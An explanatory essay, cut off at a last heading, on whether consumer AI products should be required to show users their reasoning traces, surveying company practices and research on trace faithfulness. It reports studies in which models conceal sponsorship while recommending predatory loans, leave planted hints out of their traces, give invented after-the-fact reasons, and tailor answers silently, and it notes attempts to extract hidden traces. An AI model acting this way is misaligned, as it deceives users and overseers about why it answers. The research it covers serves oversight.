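# Should consumer AI products be required to show users their reasoning traces?

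## What reasoning traces are and what consumers are shown today

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it gives a final answer. That working is the reasoning trace, which many researchers call the chain of thought. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now run on reasoning models. On a hard question, the trace can be many times longer than the answer.

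Few users of these assistants ever see the raw trace, which is the reasoning text exactly as the model generated it. The leading American companies show either a reasoning summary, which is a shorter text about the trace usually written by a second model, or nothing. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI return the raw trace to programmers who use their models. A law that required companies to "show the reasoning" would therefore have to specify which text they must show.

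### From question to answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. An ordinary chatbot starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first writes in a kind of scratchpad. The scratchpad becomes part of the text the model works from, so the model can write down an intermediate result and later use it or correct it.

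Developers get this behavior through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. According to OpenAI, quoted in Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024), this training taught o1 to catch its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on mathematics questions rose logarithmically with the number of reasoning tokens it was allowed, so each doubling brought roughly the same gain. OpenAI tells developers to expect a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per question, and to set aside at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together when they start experimenting.

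In *What Is Reasoning* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher describes reasoning traces as plain text that the model writes as part of its response. His example is gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. It writes a marker that opens an "analysis" channel, followed by its working, then another marker that opens a "final" channel, followed by the answer. Ordinary software uses the markers to separate the working from the answer. A line such as "Reasoning: low" in the model's instructions is enough to shorten the reasoning.

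So a company that hides a trace does so after the model has written it, in the software that sorts the output. Showing it to users would require no new research.

### One problem, three texts

Take the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, a sample question in Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers. An open-weight model (one, like gpt-oss, with downloadable weights) gives whoever runs it the raw trace, and such traces can be long and confusing, as Ronacher notes. Here is an invented specimen, much shorter than many real ones:

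> Okay, GCD of 1071 and 462. Could factor both. 462 = 2 × 231 = 2 × 3 × 77, so 2 × 3 × 7 × 11. 1071: digits add up to 9, so 9 × 119. 119 is prime? No, 7 × 17. So the common factors are 3 and 7, which gives 21. Let me double-check with Euclid. 1071 − 924 = 147. 462 − 441 = 21. 147 / 21 = 7 exactly. Yes, 21. Does the user want the steps? Probably. Euclid is shorter to explain, go with that.

The sample summary in Anthropic's documentation is a good deal neater. Put into words, it runs:

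> Use Euclid's method. Two 462s go into 1071, with 147 left over. Three 147s go into 462, with 21 left over. Seven 21s make exactly 147. The GCD is 21.

And the answer, in one version of the sample:

> The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21.

If Anthropic's summary described the invented trace, which it does not, every line would be correct, but readers would still misunderstand how the model got its answer. In that trace, the model found 21 by factoring and used Euclid's method only as a check. Summary fidelity is how accurately a summary reflects the raw trace, whereas faithfulness is how accurately the raw trace reflects what actually determined the answer. If a trace is unfaithful, even a perfect summary of it would mislead readers as much as a poor summary of a faithful trace.

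A summary can also be long. In OpenAI's sample for developers, the question is the capital of France, and the answer is six words long while the summary is more than seventy. The summary is written in the first person and includes a thought about adding a hint of the city's charm, though the answer contains none. A reader could easily mistake the summary for the model's own reasoning.

### How a company makes the summary

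Anthropic gives the fullest description of the process. While the reasoning model writes its trace, a different model summarizes it, quickly enough for the summary to appear on screen as the work continues. The reasoning model never receives the summary and uses the full trace both to write its answer and to continue the conversation. To keep the trace available without revealing it, Anthropic sends an encrypted copy alongside the summary to the developer's software, which returns the encrypted trace with the next request. Only Anthropic can decrypt it. The company's brief explanation for summarizing is that it prevents misuse.

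Google's summaries of Gemini's reasoning are also one-way. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, called them "purely cosmetic", according to VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. He meant to reassure developers that the change had not made the model worse. But if a summary does not affect the answer, a mistake in the summary does not change the answer either, so users cannot catch the mistake by comparing the two.

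The company also decides how much a summary contains. In July 2026, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, complained on OpenAI's forum that its reasoning summaries had shrunk. In the thread, *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, the user described sending the same puzzle to the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, through Codex and through the paid developer interface, asking for detailed summaries both times. The puzzle was to find the one counterfeit among twelve coins in three weighings and determine whether it was heavy or light. Codex returned five headings, such as "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle", while the developer interface returned whole paragraphs on what the solution had to cover and how to word it. This is one user's test on one puzzle, and OpenAI may have changed the setting since. Still, both outputs were "reasoning summaries", and either would satisfy a statute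 that used the phrase without defining it.

### What each product shows in late 2026

Companies offer their models in two ways, with different policies for each. Consumers use an app or website, while programmers use a developer interface (an API) that lets their own software send questions and receive text. A homework helper or a bank's chatbot may well be Claude or GPT under another company's brand. The table lists apps and APIs separately. A dash means it is unclear from the developer documentation what the app currently shows.

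| Product | Consumer app | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and other GPT models | Summary at o1's launch; the GPT-6 help page does not specify the current display | Never the raw trace; summary on request |
| Claude | Summary in an expandable section, sometimes cut short | Never the raw trace; on newer models nothing readable unless the developer requests a summary |
| Gemini | Summary, as of May 2025 | Answer only by default; summary on request |
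| Grok | – | Encrypted trace; readable summary for Grok 4.7 |
| DeepSeek | Full trace for R1 in January 2025 | Full trace for V4 |
| Kimi | – | Reasoning text in a field of its own |
| gpt-oss | Depends on who runs the model | Full trace |

Anthropic documents its app most clearly. According to its *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, Claude users see a timer while the model works, then a "Thinking" section above the response with a summary they can click to open. Anthropic recommends reading the summary to verify how Claude reached its conclusion. Occasionally, the company's safety systems flag something in the reasoning as potentially harmful, and the text breaks off with a notice that the rest is unavailable. Users cannot turn thinking off on the most recent models, so every conversation with them may have a trace behind it.

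The developer interface is stricter. Anthropic states that no setting there returns the raw trace. On its newer models (Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus releases, the whole Fable and Mythos lines, the current Sonnet and Haiku), even the summary is off by default, and the response's reasoning field is empty unless the developer requests the summary. Asking the model to include its internal reasoning in the answer may not work either, since several of these models can refuse such requests under a category named "reasoning_extraction".

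The available information on ChatGPT is less complete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains at length which subscribers can choose which level of thinking, from Instant to Pro, but does not mention what they can see of it. An earlier help page, *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, describes a short preamble before the reasoning starts and an option for users to add instructions while it is under way. OpenAI tells developers that it does not expose raw reasoning, that it provides a summary only if they opt in, and that for its latest models it may first require them to verify their organization.

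Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers models up to Gemini 3.8 but not yet Gemini 4, describes a similar arrangement for developers. The interface returns only the final output by default, but developers can turn on summaries. Even then, a simple request may yield no summary because there was too little reasoning to condense, and reasoning in the form of images may have no text summary. According to xAI's *Reasoning*, last updated on November 23, 2026, the company encrypts the reasoning and provides readable summaries for Grok 4.7.

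*ChatGPT Leads in AI Thinking Traces, Gemini Lags Behind* (Smith) describes a comparison of the three biggest apps by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about the practical use of AI. He put ChatGPT ahead. It offered a short list of steps in the chat and a detailed sidebar, while Claude's display was more condensed, with calculations and code harder to see, and Gemini had a "big weak spot". The news item is undated and machine-written, so its details deserve little weight, but it suggests that apps which all "show a summary" can give users quite different things to check.

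DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, by contrast, give developers the chain of thought. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* specifies that the developer interface for its V4 model returns it in a field beside the answer, and Moonshot AI provides a field of the same name for its Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines receives every token it writes, without needing permission, and decides what, if anything, to pass on to customers. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models expose their raw chain of thought, but its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* notes that the models on OpenAI's own servers will not offer this "for the time being".

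These technical defaults affect what consumers can see. A tutoring app built on a recent Claude model receives no readable reasoning unless its developer changes the setting, so by default it has none to show its pupils. Anthropic recommends this default for products that do not display reasoning because the answer starts to appear sooner. A legal duty that applied only to the company that trained the model would not cover the developer's choice of setting. A duty that applied only to the developer could require it to show, at most, the summary it can receive from Anthropic.

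Developers also pay for reasoning they cannot see. Anthropic charges them for all the tokens in the full trace, not for those in the summary, so the billed token count does not match the visible text. Leaving out the summary saves time but does not reduce the charge. OpenAI charges for hidden reasoning at the same rate as ordinary output, and warns that a request can hit its length limit while the model is still reasoning, in which case the developer pays but receives no visible answer. Subscribers to consumer apps are affected indirectly. Anthropic explains that higher effort levels in the Claude app use more tokens and exhaust a user's allowance faster.

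### How practice moved, 2024 to 2026

When OpenAI launched o1 on September 12, 2024, ChatGPT users saw a summary of the model's reasoning, and developers saw none of the reasoning they were paying for. Willison reproduces OpenAI's published reasons. OpenAI wanted to monitor the trace, for instance for signs that the model was manipulating a user. It thought monitoring would work only if the model could express itself freely there, so it would not train the trace to comply with its policies or please readers. An untrained trace might contain things that OpenAI did not want to show the public directly. OpenAI also cited user experience, without elaborating, and competitive advantage. Willison took this last reason to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train their own models on its traces, a practice called distillation.

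The monitoring argument concerns what a company should not do to a trace, and it justifies hiding the trace only if an unpolished trace is also unfit to show users. OpenAI made this argument conditional on the trace being faithful and legible, while the commercial reason applies without that condition. Willison, who builds software on these models, called the decision a step backwards because he could run a complex prompt but not find out how the model had processed it.

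In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, and showed its entire trace to anyone who used the app. OpenAI had worried about imitators, but DeepSeek told developers that they could "view, display, and distill" the reasoning. Within weeks OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users fuller summaries, though still not the raw text.

Anthropic at first went further. On February 24, 2025, it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and showed the raw thinking to developers and paying subscribers. In its announcement, Anthropic argued that showing the trace would make answers easier to understand and check, that researchers could look for contradictions between what the model wrote privately and what it told the user, and that the traces were often interesting to read. It also noted that the text would seem colder than Claude's usual manner and would include wrong or half-formed ideas,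 because Anthropic had not given the trace its usual character training. It could not promise that the trace was faithful, since its results so far suggested that models very often base decisions on factors they do not mention. Anthropic also warned that people trying to break the model's safeguards might learn from the trace and, much more speculatively, that a model that learned in training that its reasoning would be public might start to hide things. It called the display a research preview and said it would reconsider for later models.

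Anthropic did so quickly. For the Claude 4 models, released that May, its documentation describes a summary in place of the full thinking. Google made the same change that month. It had removed raw traces from its developer interface some months earlier but left them visible in AI Studio, its workbench for developers. On the day of Google's I/O conference, a staff member confirmed in a forum thread titled *Massive Regression* that AI Studio would now show summaries too. The developers in the thread were angry, and one wrote that the raw text had been incredibly helpful for finding where the model went wrong.

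In his reply in *Massive Regression*, Kilpatrick accepted that developers had good uses for raw traces and said Google could explore bringing them back to AI Studio. But he thought summaries were a real improvement for the Gemini app, because only a very small percentage of its users read the traces or ever would. He gave no figure and was defending a decision his company had just made, but Google is in a position to know how often people open that panel. The developers' complaints don't contradict him, since they were not ordinary consumers. He also wrote that raw traces might become a critical requirement for all AI systems as models carry out more actions while reasoning.

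So far the large American companies have instead moved toward showing less of their models' reasoning. xAI released Grok 3 Mini in April 2025 with accessible raw traces, according to a model listing by the file-storage company Box, but by November 2026 it was encrypting its models' reasoning. In 2026, Anthropic changed its default from a summary to an empty field between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Its older models had also shown developers a few more detailed lines at the start of each summary, which were useful for improving prompts. Claude Mythos Preview dropped those lines.

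Some newer restrictions apply even to the encrypted copies. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI began discarding stored reasoning when a developer edits earlier parts of a conversation or resubmits it under a different user identifier. OpenAI already discarded stored reasoning when a conversation moved to another organization, and it describes these removals as a safeguard against distillation. Anthropic ties its latest models' encrypted reasoning to the account that produced it or a linked account.

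A paper that circulated in the summer of 2026 showed how to extract hidden traces from closed models. Ronacher wrote his essay after that, while people online were discussing how to trick models into revealing their traces. When he asked GPT-5.6 Terra to check the essay's spelling and grammar, OpenAI's safety filters blocked the request, so he used Kimi to finish.

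## Stating what the requirement is meant to achieve

Companies give fairly specific reasons for hiding reasoning traces, but the case for showing them often rests on transparency, a term that covers several aims requiring different information. In *Challenges for Transparency*, Weller (2017) listed eight such aims, from helping a developer debug a system to letting someone who was refused credit challenge the decision, and suggested that each may need its own kind of explanation and measure of success.

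In two of Weller's eight goals, the explanation benefits someone other than the person who receives it. A company explains its system to make users feel comfortable and keep using it, or to get them to buy something. Weller cites a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library photocopier. They succeeded 60 percent of the time when they gave no reason, 93 percent when they gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies", and 94 percent when they gave a real one. A displayed reasoning trace could reassure users in much the same way, whether or not they read it.

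Suppose someone is $400 short for a car repair and asks a chatbot where to borrow until payday. The chatbot recommends a payday lender and says the charge is 15 percent. The table lists six aims a law might have here. The last applies when a lender's own AI system turns the borrower down.

| Aim | What the borrower might do differently | Least information needed | Best carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
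| Judge whether the answer is right | Check the terms, or borrow elsewhere | The lender's published terms | Source list, with a confidence figure as a prompt to check |
| Learn why it came out as it did | Correct a wrong assumption and ask again | The facts the answer depended on | Trace, if faithful |
| Stop or redirect an agent | Halt an application before it goes out | The next step, and whether it can be undone | Action log, with a plan |
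| Detect hidden influence | Discount the advice, or ask for alternatives | Who pays or instructs the chatbot | Sponsorship notice, with the trace as a check on it |
| Check charges | Dispute a bill, or choose a cheaper setting | A count the seller cannot inflate | Independently verified token count |
| Contest a decision | Correct an error, or appeal | The grounds, the data used and where to appeal | Statement of reasons, backed by a log |

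### Whether the answer is right, and why the model gave it

The 15 percent may be accurate as a fee for two weeks. Over a year it comes to about 390 percent, the figure the borrower needs to compare the loan with a credit card. The borrower can quickly check what period the fee covers on the lender's fee page. Reading the trace may not reveal a mistake, because a model that misread the fee page would probably repeat the misreading in its reasoning.

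Users seem to want sources too. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, along with 94 people who build it and 56 who work on policy. For a low-stakes question, 72 percent of the users put sources among the three most useful features. When the question was about health, the share choosing a statement of what the system should not be used for rose from 12 to 44 percent. The survey covered thirteen features, including plain-language explanations but not reasoning traces, so it doesn't show how users would have ranked a trace.

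In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), adding sources to wrong answers lowered participants' agreement with those answers from 78.2 to 68.2 percent, while adding a written explanation raised it to 82.8 percent. The explanations were arguments for the answer, not reasoning traces. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source.

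A confidence figure is more limited. People interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) used such figures to decide when to look something up, but many found them insufficient alone and wanted to know how the system produced them. If the borrower saw "low confidence", they would know to check the fee page but not what is on it. Smith and colleagues found a 55-point gap between how important users considered confidence marks and how available they found them.

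Some useful information, such as how often a product is wrong, belongs outside the chat because a trace of a single conversation cannot show it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed that AI companies publish how often their products give wrong medical, legal or financial advice. A borrower who knew that one in ten of a product's answers about loans was wrong would have a reason to check the answer they received.

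The trace is hardest to replace when the borrower wants to know why the chatbot chose this lender. It might contain a line such as "user is short of cash, so a bank will probably refuse". A borrower with good credit could then correct the assumption and ask again. Neither a source list nor a confidence figure would reveal this assumption. The borrower could partly test for it by repeating the question with one fact changed, but answers vary from run to run, so a single comparison may mislead.

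### Stopping an agent in time

If the borrower lets an AI agent fill in the application, they need to know whether it is about to send bank details to the lender and whether anyone can undo that. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that existing products gave people uniform, high-volume logs. It recommends showing milestones, collapsing routine actions, letting users edit the plan before work starts, and providing controls to pause, stop and roll back. *Plover* (2026), a system for steering agents that operate graphical interfaces, also uses an editable plan, because participants in an earlier study had struggled to keep track of changes to the plan.

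The trace may also be useful here. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, points out that the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has gone astray, and that seeing it can let someone step in before a destructive action. This is plausible for an engineer watching an agent. For the borrower, a required pause before anything irreversible gives the same warning without making them read pages of reasoning.

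Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and proposed six interface features that a law could require, including visible "thoughts, plans, and actions" and the ability to interrupt the agent or take over from it. They warned that too little detail undermines oversight and too much overwhelms people. They advised regulators to start with features that companies have little reason to provide without a requirement, and gave visible thoughts as an example of a feature many developers already offered. The restrictions that OpenAI and Anthropic added in 2026 make that example less convincing.

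### Finding out who is behind the advice

A chatbot may recommend a lender because the lender pays the company that runs the chatbot. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models treated users when given instructions that favored sponsors. GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory loan in 71 percent of trials. In a separate flight-booking test, models that brought up a sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with twelve models. Two older OpenAI models that were told to promote payday lenders did so to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials.

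Maier and colleagues also showed, by accident, what a trace can add. They used another model to judge whether each reply concealed the sponsorship, and at first they gave it the traces as well as the replies. It recorded concealment in only 3 percent of cases, because the traces repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the instructions. In the corrected results, ten open-weight models concealed the sponsorship 72 percent of the time on average. So the trace contained a fact that the user needed and the reply left out. But the judge was a model that processed every word of the raw trace.

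A law requiring the company to name its sponsors could give the borrower the same fact in one sentence, but that may not be enough. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book. When a chatbot pushed sponsored titles, 61.2 percent chose one, compared with 22.4 percent with an ordinary search page. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the chatbot figure only to 55.5 percent, which was not a statistically significant drop, although people became better at identifying the promoted books.

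Asking for a neutral comparison table first worked better in Maier and colleagues' flight test, cutting sponsored recommendations by the ten open-weight models from 46.9 to 1.0 percent. A list of other lenders with their annual rates might therefore help the borrower more than knowing about the sponsorship, though Maier and colleagues did not expect price comparison to solve the payday-loan case.

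*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that models tilt their advice toward their own opinions, praising or criticizing one side without saying that they hold a view. A company has no payment or instruction to disclose in such cases. The researchers found the pattern by classifying replies in bulk, and a borrower who saw only one conversation could hardly have noticed it.

### Checking the bill

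Most consumers pay a flat subscription or nothing, so the billing argument mainly concerns developers, such as whoever built the borrower's lending app. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a single request billed for 2,624 hidden reasoning tokens. Because the tokens are hidden, the developer has to trust the company's count.

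A seller can overstate the token count even when users can see the trace and count the tokens themselves. As Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Token Inflation*, the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, and the seller can report a longer split than the model used. With the full reasoning visible, the researchers could still overstate the count by 50.85 percent without triggering a statistical audit.

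Hidden reasoning left far more room for overcharging. *CoIn* (2025) had proposed that companies submit a coded record of the trace, in blocks, to an outside auditor. Hoque and colleagues got past this check by submitting the genuine blocks several times, which inflated the count by 1,469 percent on average. At that rate, a correct bill of $100 would become about $1,569. They tested auditing methods, not any company's actual bills, so they showed only that overcharging could go unnoticed.

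The proposed remedy is evidence that the seller does not control, such as secure hardware that certifies the token count or a third party that reruns the request. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) also argues that audits should not depend on seeing the full trace. A legislator worried about billing should regulate how sellers count tokens.

### Contesting a refusal

When a lender's AI system rejects a loan application, the borrower has to decide whether to correct something, appeal or give up. The statement "We recorded your monthly income as $1,200" gives the borrower enough to act on if the true figure is $2,100. Weller treats helping the borrower decide as a separate aim from giving an expert a detailed record for tracing a failure step by step. The expert may well want the reasoning trace, the stored data and a log of what the system did, but the borrower needs the grounds for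 the refusal and someone to complain to. Existing law already provides some rights of this kind.

### The claim that users are entitled to the trace

One argument for disclosure, made by O'Shei, is that users pay for the reasoning tokens, which is true whether or not the traces help anyone. Willison made a similar complaint about o1 in 2024. Weller describes similar reasoning behind a Bulgarian law that required much government software to be open source, which supporters defended because taxpayers had paid for the software.

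The strongest version of the argument is that a user should be able to read the reasoning trace because the model wrote it for them, from their own account of their debts and payday, and used it to advise them. At present the company can read the trace but the user can't. A study showing that users ignore traces wouldn't rebut this argument, just as patients don't lose the right to see their medical records by not understanding them.

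Pan replies in *The Show Your Work UX Trap* that the answer is the product, while the trace is debugging output for engineers. People who buy a service routinely pay for work they never see. The argument that users have paid for the trace also doesn't apply to everyone. Someone using a free chatbot has not paid for any tokens, and in a lending app the developer has paid for them, not the borrower.

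This reply is effective against a duty to display the trace in every conversation, but weaker against a duty to provide it on request, which is how people usually get access to their records. A right to the trace on request would also have to cover the raw trace, since a summary is a different text. It would still have to be weighed against privacy, security and trade secrets.

### Letting experts read for everyone

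Most borrowers will never read a trace, but the requirement might still protect them if a few do. Contract scholars have long argued that a few buyers who read the small print can push sellers to offer better terms to everyone. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen note that people have used this "informed minority" argument to resist regulation, though hardly anyone had checked whether enough buyers read the terms for it to work.

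The best example for traces is Grok 4. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's new model sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes buying a $22.50 subscription, asking the model which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict, and reproducing the behavior on the first attempt. The trace showed a search for Musk's posts on the subject. The press soon covered the story, including The Journal in *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. Four days after Willison's post, xAI announced that it had instructed the model not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. The change applied to all users, including those who had never opened a trace.

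This shows that the argument can work for a fault that appears in many conversations and embarrasses the company. But the most telling line was a search query, which an action log would also have exposed. Experts also see only their own conversations, so they won't catch a mistake about one borrower's fee. They would have to pose as other people to notice that a model treats users differently. In Wu and colleagues' tests, models recommended the expensive sponsored flight 64.1 percent of the time to users who seemed well-off and 48.6 percent of the time to users who seemed poorer.

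If the requirement is meant to serve expert readers, the law might give access only to them. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, suggests graduated access, with full traces for businesses in critical uses, enough data for safety researchers and auditable records for regulators. The Grok case is a reason for caution, because the discovery passed between several people on social media before Willison tested it, and a program limited to approved researchers might have excluded some of them.

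### Questions to settle before drafting

*Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) recommends deciding first whom a transparency measure serves, then its goals and its purpose, and choosing the method last. A bill that begins with "show the reasoning trace" has started at the wrong end. Its drafter should be able to answer these questions:

1. Whose decision should change: the borrower's, the app developer's, a researcher's or a regulator's?
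2. What will that person do differently, and do they have the means to do it? A warning about an agent needs a stop button, and grounds for a refusal need a route of appeal.
3. What is the least information that would allow it? If the answer is a fee page or a sponsor's name, the law can require that directly.
4. Does the person need it in every conversation, on request, or published once for everyone?
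5. Does the company gain from the display even if users learn nothing from it?
6. Does the aim survive if the trace is unfaithful? A sponsor's name in the trace is useful even if the rest misdescribes how the model chose, but a false account of why it chose this lender could leave the borrower worse off than no account.

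## Checking whether a trace tells the truth about the answer

Users can't tell from a trace alone, however carefully they read it, whether it leaves out the real reason for an answer. A borrower who finds "a bank would probably refuse" in a trace will take it as the reason the chatbot suggested a payday lender, and it may well be. But the model could have written the same line after a sponsor's instruction had already determined the suggestion. Researchers get around this by introducing a cause themselves and checking whether the trace mentions it.

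### The planted-hint test

To test whether a trace discloses what influenced an answer, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors C. They keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option, since the hint presumably caused the switch, and count how many of those traces mention the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) compares this to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and then checking whether the student admits it.

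Suppose she uses 500 questions, and the model switches to the professor's answer on 150 of them. Sixty of those traces include the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. The other 90 contain only subject-matter arguments for C. The faithfulness rate is 60 out of 150, or 40 percent. The remaining 350 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them.

The faithfulness rate does not reflect how often the hint changes a model's answer. If a second model switches its answer on only 50 questions and mentions the professor in 10 of those traces, its rate is 20 percent, half that of the first model. But it produces 40 misleading traces, compared with 90 for the first model. Anyone who quotes a faithfulness rate should also give the number of misleading traces.

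Some switches also happen by chance. A model may choose C the second time it answers a question even if the hint had no effect, and it still scores worse for not mentioning the professor. Another language model usually decides whether a trace counts as mentioning the hint, because there are thousands of traces to read.

### What the test has found

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether the traces of its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned hints the models had used. Claude's traces mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, and R1's did so 39 percent of the time. For the more worrying hints, such as one offering the answer through "unauthorized access", the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

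Anthropic then trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its written reasoning would also report more of what influenced its answers. Faithfulness rose at first but leveled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another. Anthropic also rewarded models for following wrong hints. The models learned to follow them more than 99 percent of the time, but in most of the test settings their traces mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time. In one example, the hint on a medical question wrongly points to fish as a cancer risk, and the trace argues at length that fish raises the risk.

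Those models were from early 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave a similar test to twelve open-weight reasoning models from nine developers, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One kind only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer. The other five produced 10,276 switched answers, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the difference.

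| What the hint told the model | Switched answers | Trace acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It had picked this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone broke into the answer key and found this | 3,232 | 79.4% |

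Traces were least accurate about the hints that most resemble ordinary use. People tell chatbots what an expert thinks, or remind them of what they said last week, far more often than they give them stolen answer keys.

The exact percentages are less trustworthy than the spread. R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test and 39 percent in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader notion of acknowledgment. The score also depends on the counting method, even when the traces are identical. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models, gave 82.6 percent overall. For the professor hint it gave 97.3 percent instead of 53.9, because the phrase search counted any passing mention of the professor, while the main judge also checked whether the answer depended on him. A company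 free to choose its own hints and judge could report a very flattering figure.

Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint. On average, about 87.5 percent of the traces contained them, but only 28.6 percent of the answers did. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but a keyword search can't establish that, because an answer to a quiz question has little reason to discuss where it came from. The gap still favors disclosure, because even when a trace leaves things out, a user who sees only the answer misses more, as the sponsorship tests by Maier and colleagues also suggested.

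### Influences that arrive through email and other tools

An assistant that can open a user's email or saved notes reads a lot that isn't in the user's message, and any of it can influence the answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether these influences appear in traces as readily as influences from the message itself.

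The researchers wrote scenarios, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and added text that revealed the user's leanings, such as liberal or conservative. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as if the model had just looked it up. Sometimes the text stated the leaning outright, and sometimes the model had to infer it from raw emails, chat messages or browsing history. The researchers ran 5,100 of these prompts on fifteen open-weight models. A trace passed only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user, which was a stricter standard than in the planted-hint test.

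Between 43 and 58 percent of the answers followed the user's leaning, depending on the condition. For all fifteen models, the decision appeared in the trace less often when the leaning came through a tool, and less often when the model had to infer it. Among all eligible prompts that contained a cue, silent tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common for tool results than for user messages. The researchers wrote in the tool call instead of letting the models choose to make it, so behavior in real products may differ.

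Instructions did little to fix this. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every piece of information to its source, the gap narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed largely because the models more often tailored their answers to the user's own message without saying so. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

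They also tested how much a trace helps a reader spot the tailoring. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored each conversation for signs of it. It would score a tailored reply higher than an untailored one about 71 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Most of that performance came from the answer alone. Adding the trace improved the figure by one or two points when the cue was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the cue came through a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o mini, gained two to three points from the trace in every condition.

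Suppose the borrower's assistant finds an overdue rent notice in their inbox and infers that the borrower will accept any terms. Gema and colleagues tested opinions and expertise rather than money troubles, but their results suggest that a trace is especially likely to leave out this kind of inference.

### Asking the model afterwards

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives legislators a good reason not to skip the trace and just require chatbots to explain themselves when a user asks. The researchers inserted a sentence at the start of a model's reasoning, and the model continued as though it had written the sentence itself. When the model was asked to list the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, the inserted sentence ruled out Einstein. The stated reason was either that the model hated humans or, more mildly, that pseudoscientific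 groups had misused his name.

Across 50 requests of this type, three open-weight models normally included the expected item more than 99 percent of the time. After the insertion, they included it between 7 and 44 percent of the time, depending on the model and the reason. The text in a trace can therefore change the answer.

The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. Qwen3-8B gave the inserted reason in 1 percent of cases when it was hateful and 14.2 percent when it was mild. The figures were 5.1 and 35.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1, and 17.9 and 70.9 percent for Qwen3-235B. Otherwise the models tended to give a more respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. Hao and colleagues seem to have asked after every run, including those in which R1 had kept Einstein on the list, so R1's true rates are probably higher. Even so, anyone reading the raw trace would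 have seen the inserted reason every time. A model asked for an explanation writes new text, which on this evidence can be worse than the trace it replaces.

Hao and colleagues left out closed models because their traces are not public. Gema and colleagues also used only open-weight models, as did Young. Outsiders who want to test ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini today can examine only summaries of the traces, and when a summary omits the hint, they cannot tell whether the model or the summarizer left it out. A disclosure mandate would therefore apply mainly to products whose traces independent researchers have not been able to check.

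### The dispute over whether a trace is an explanation

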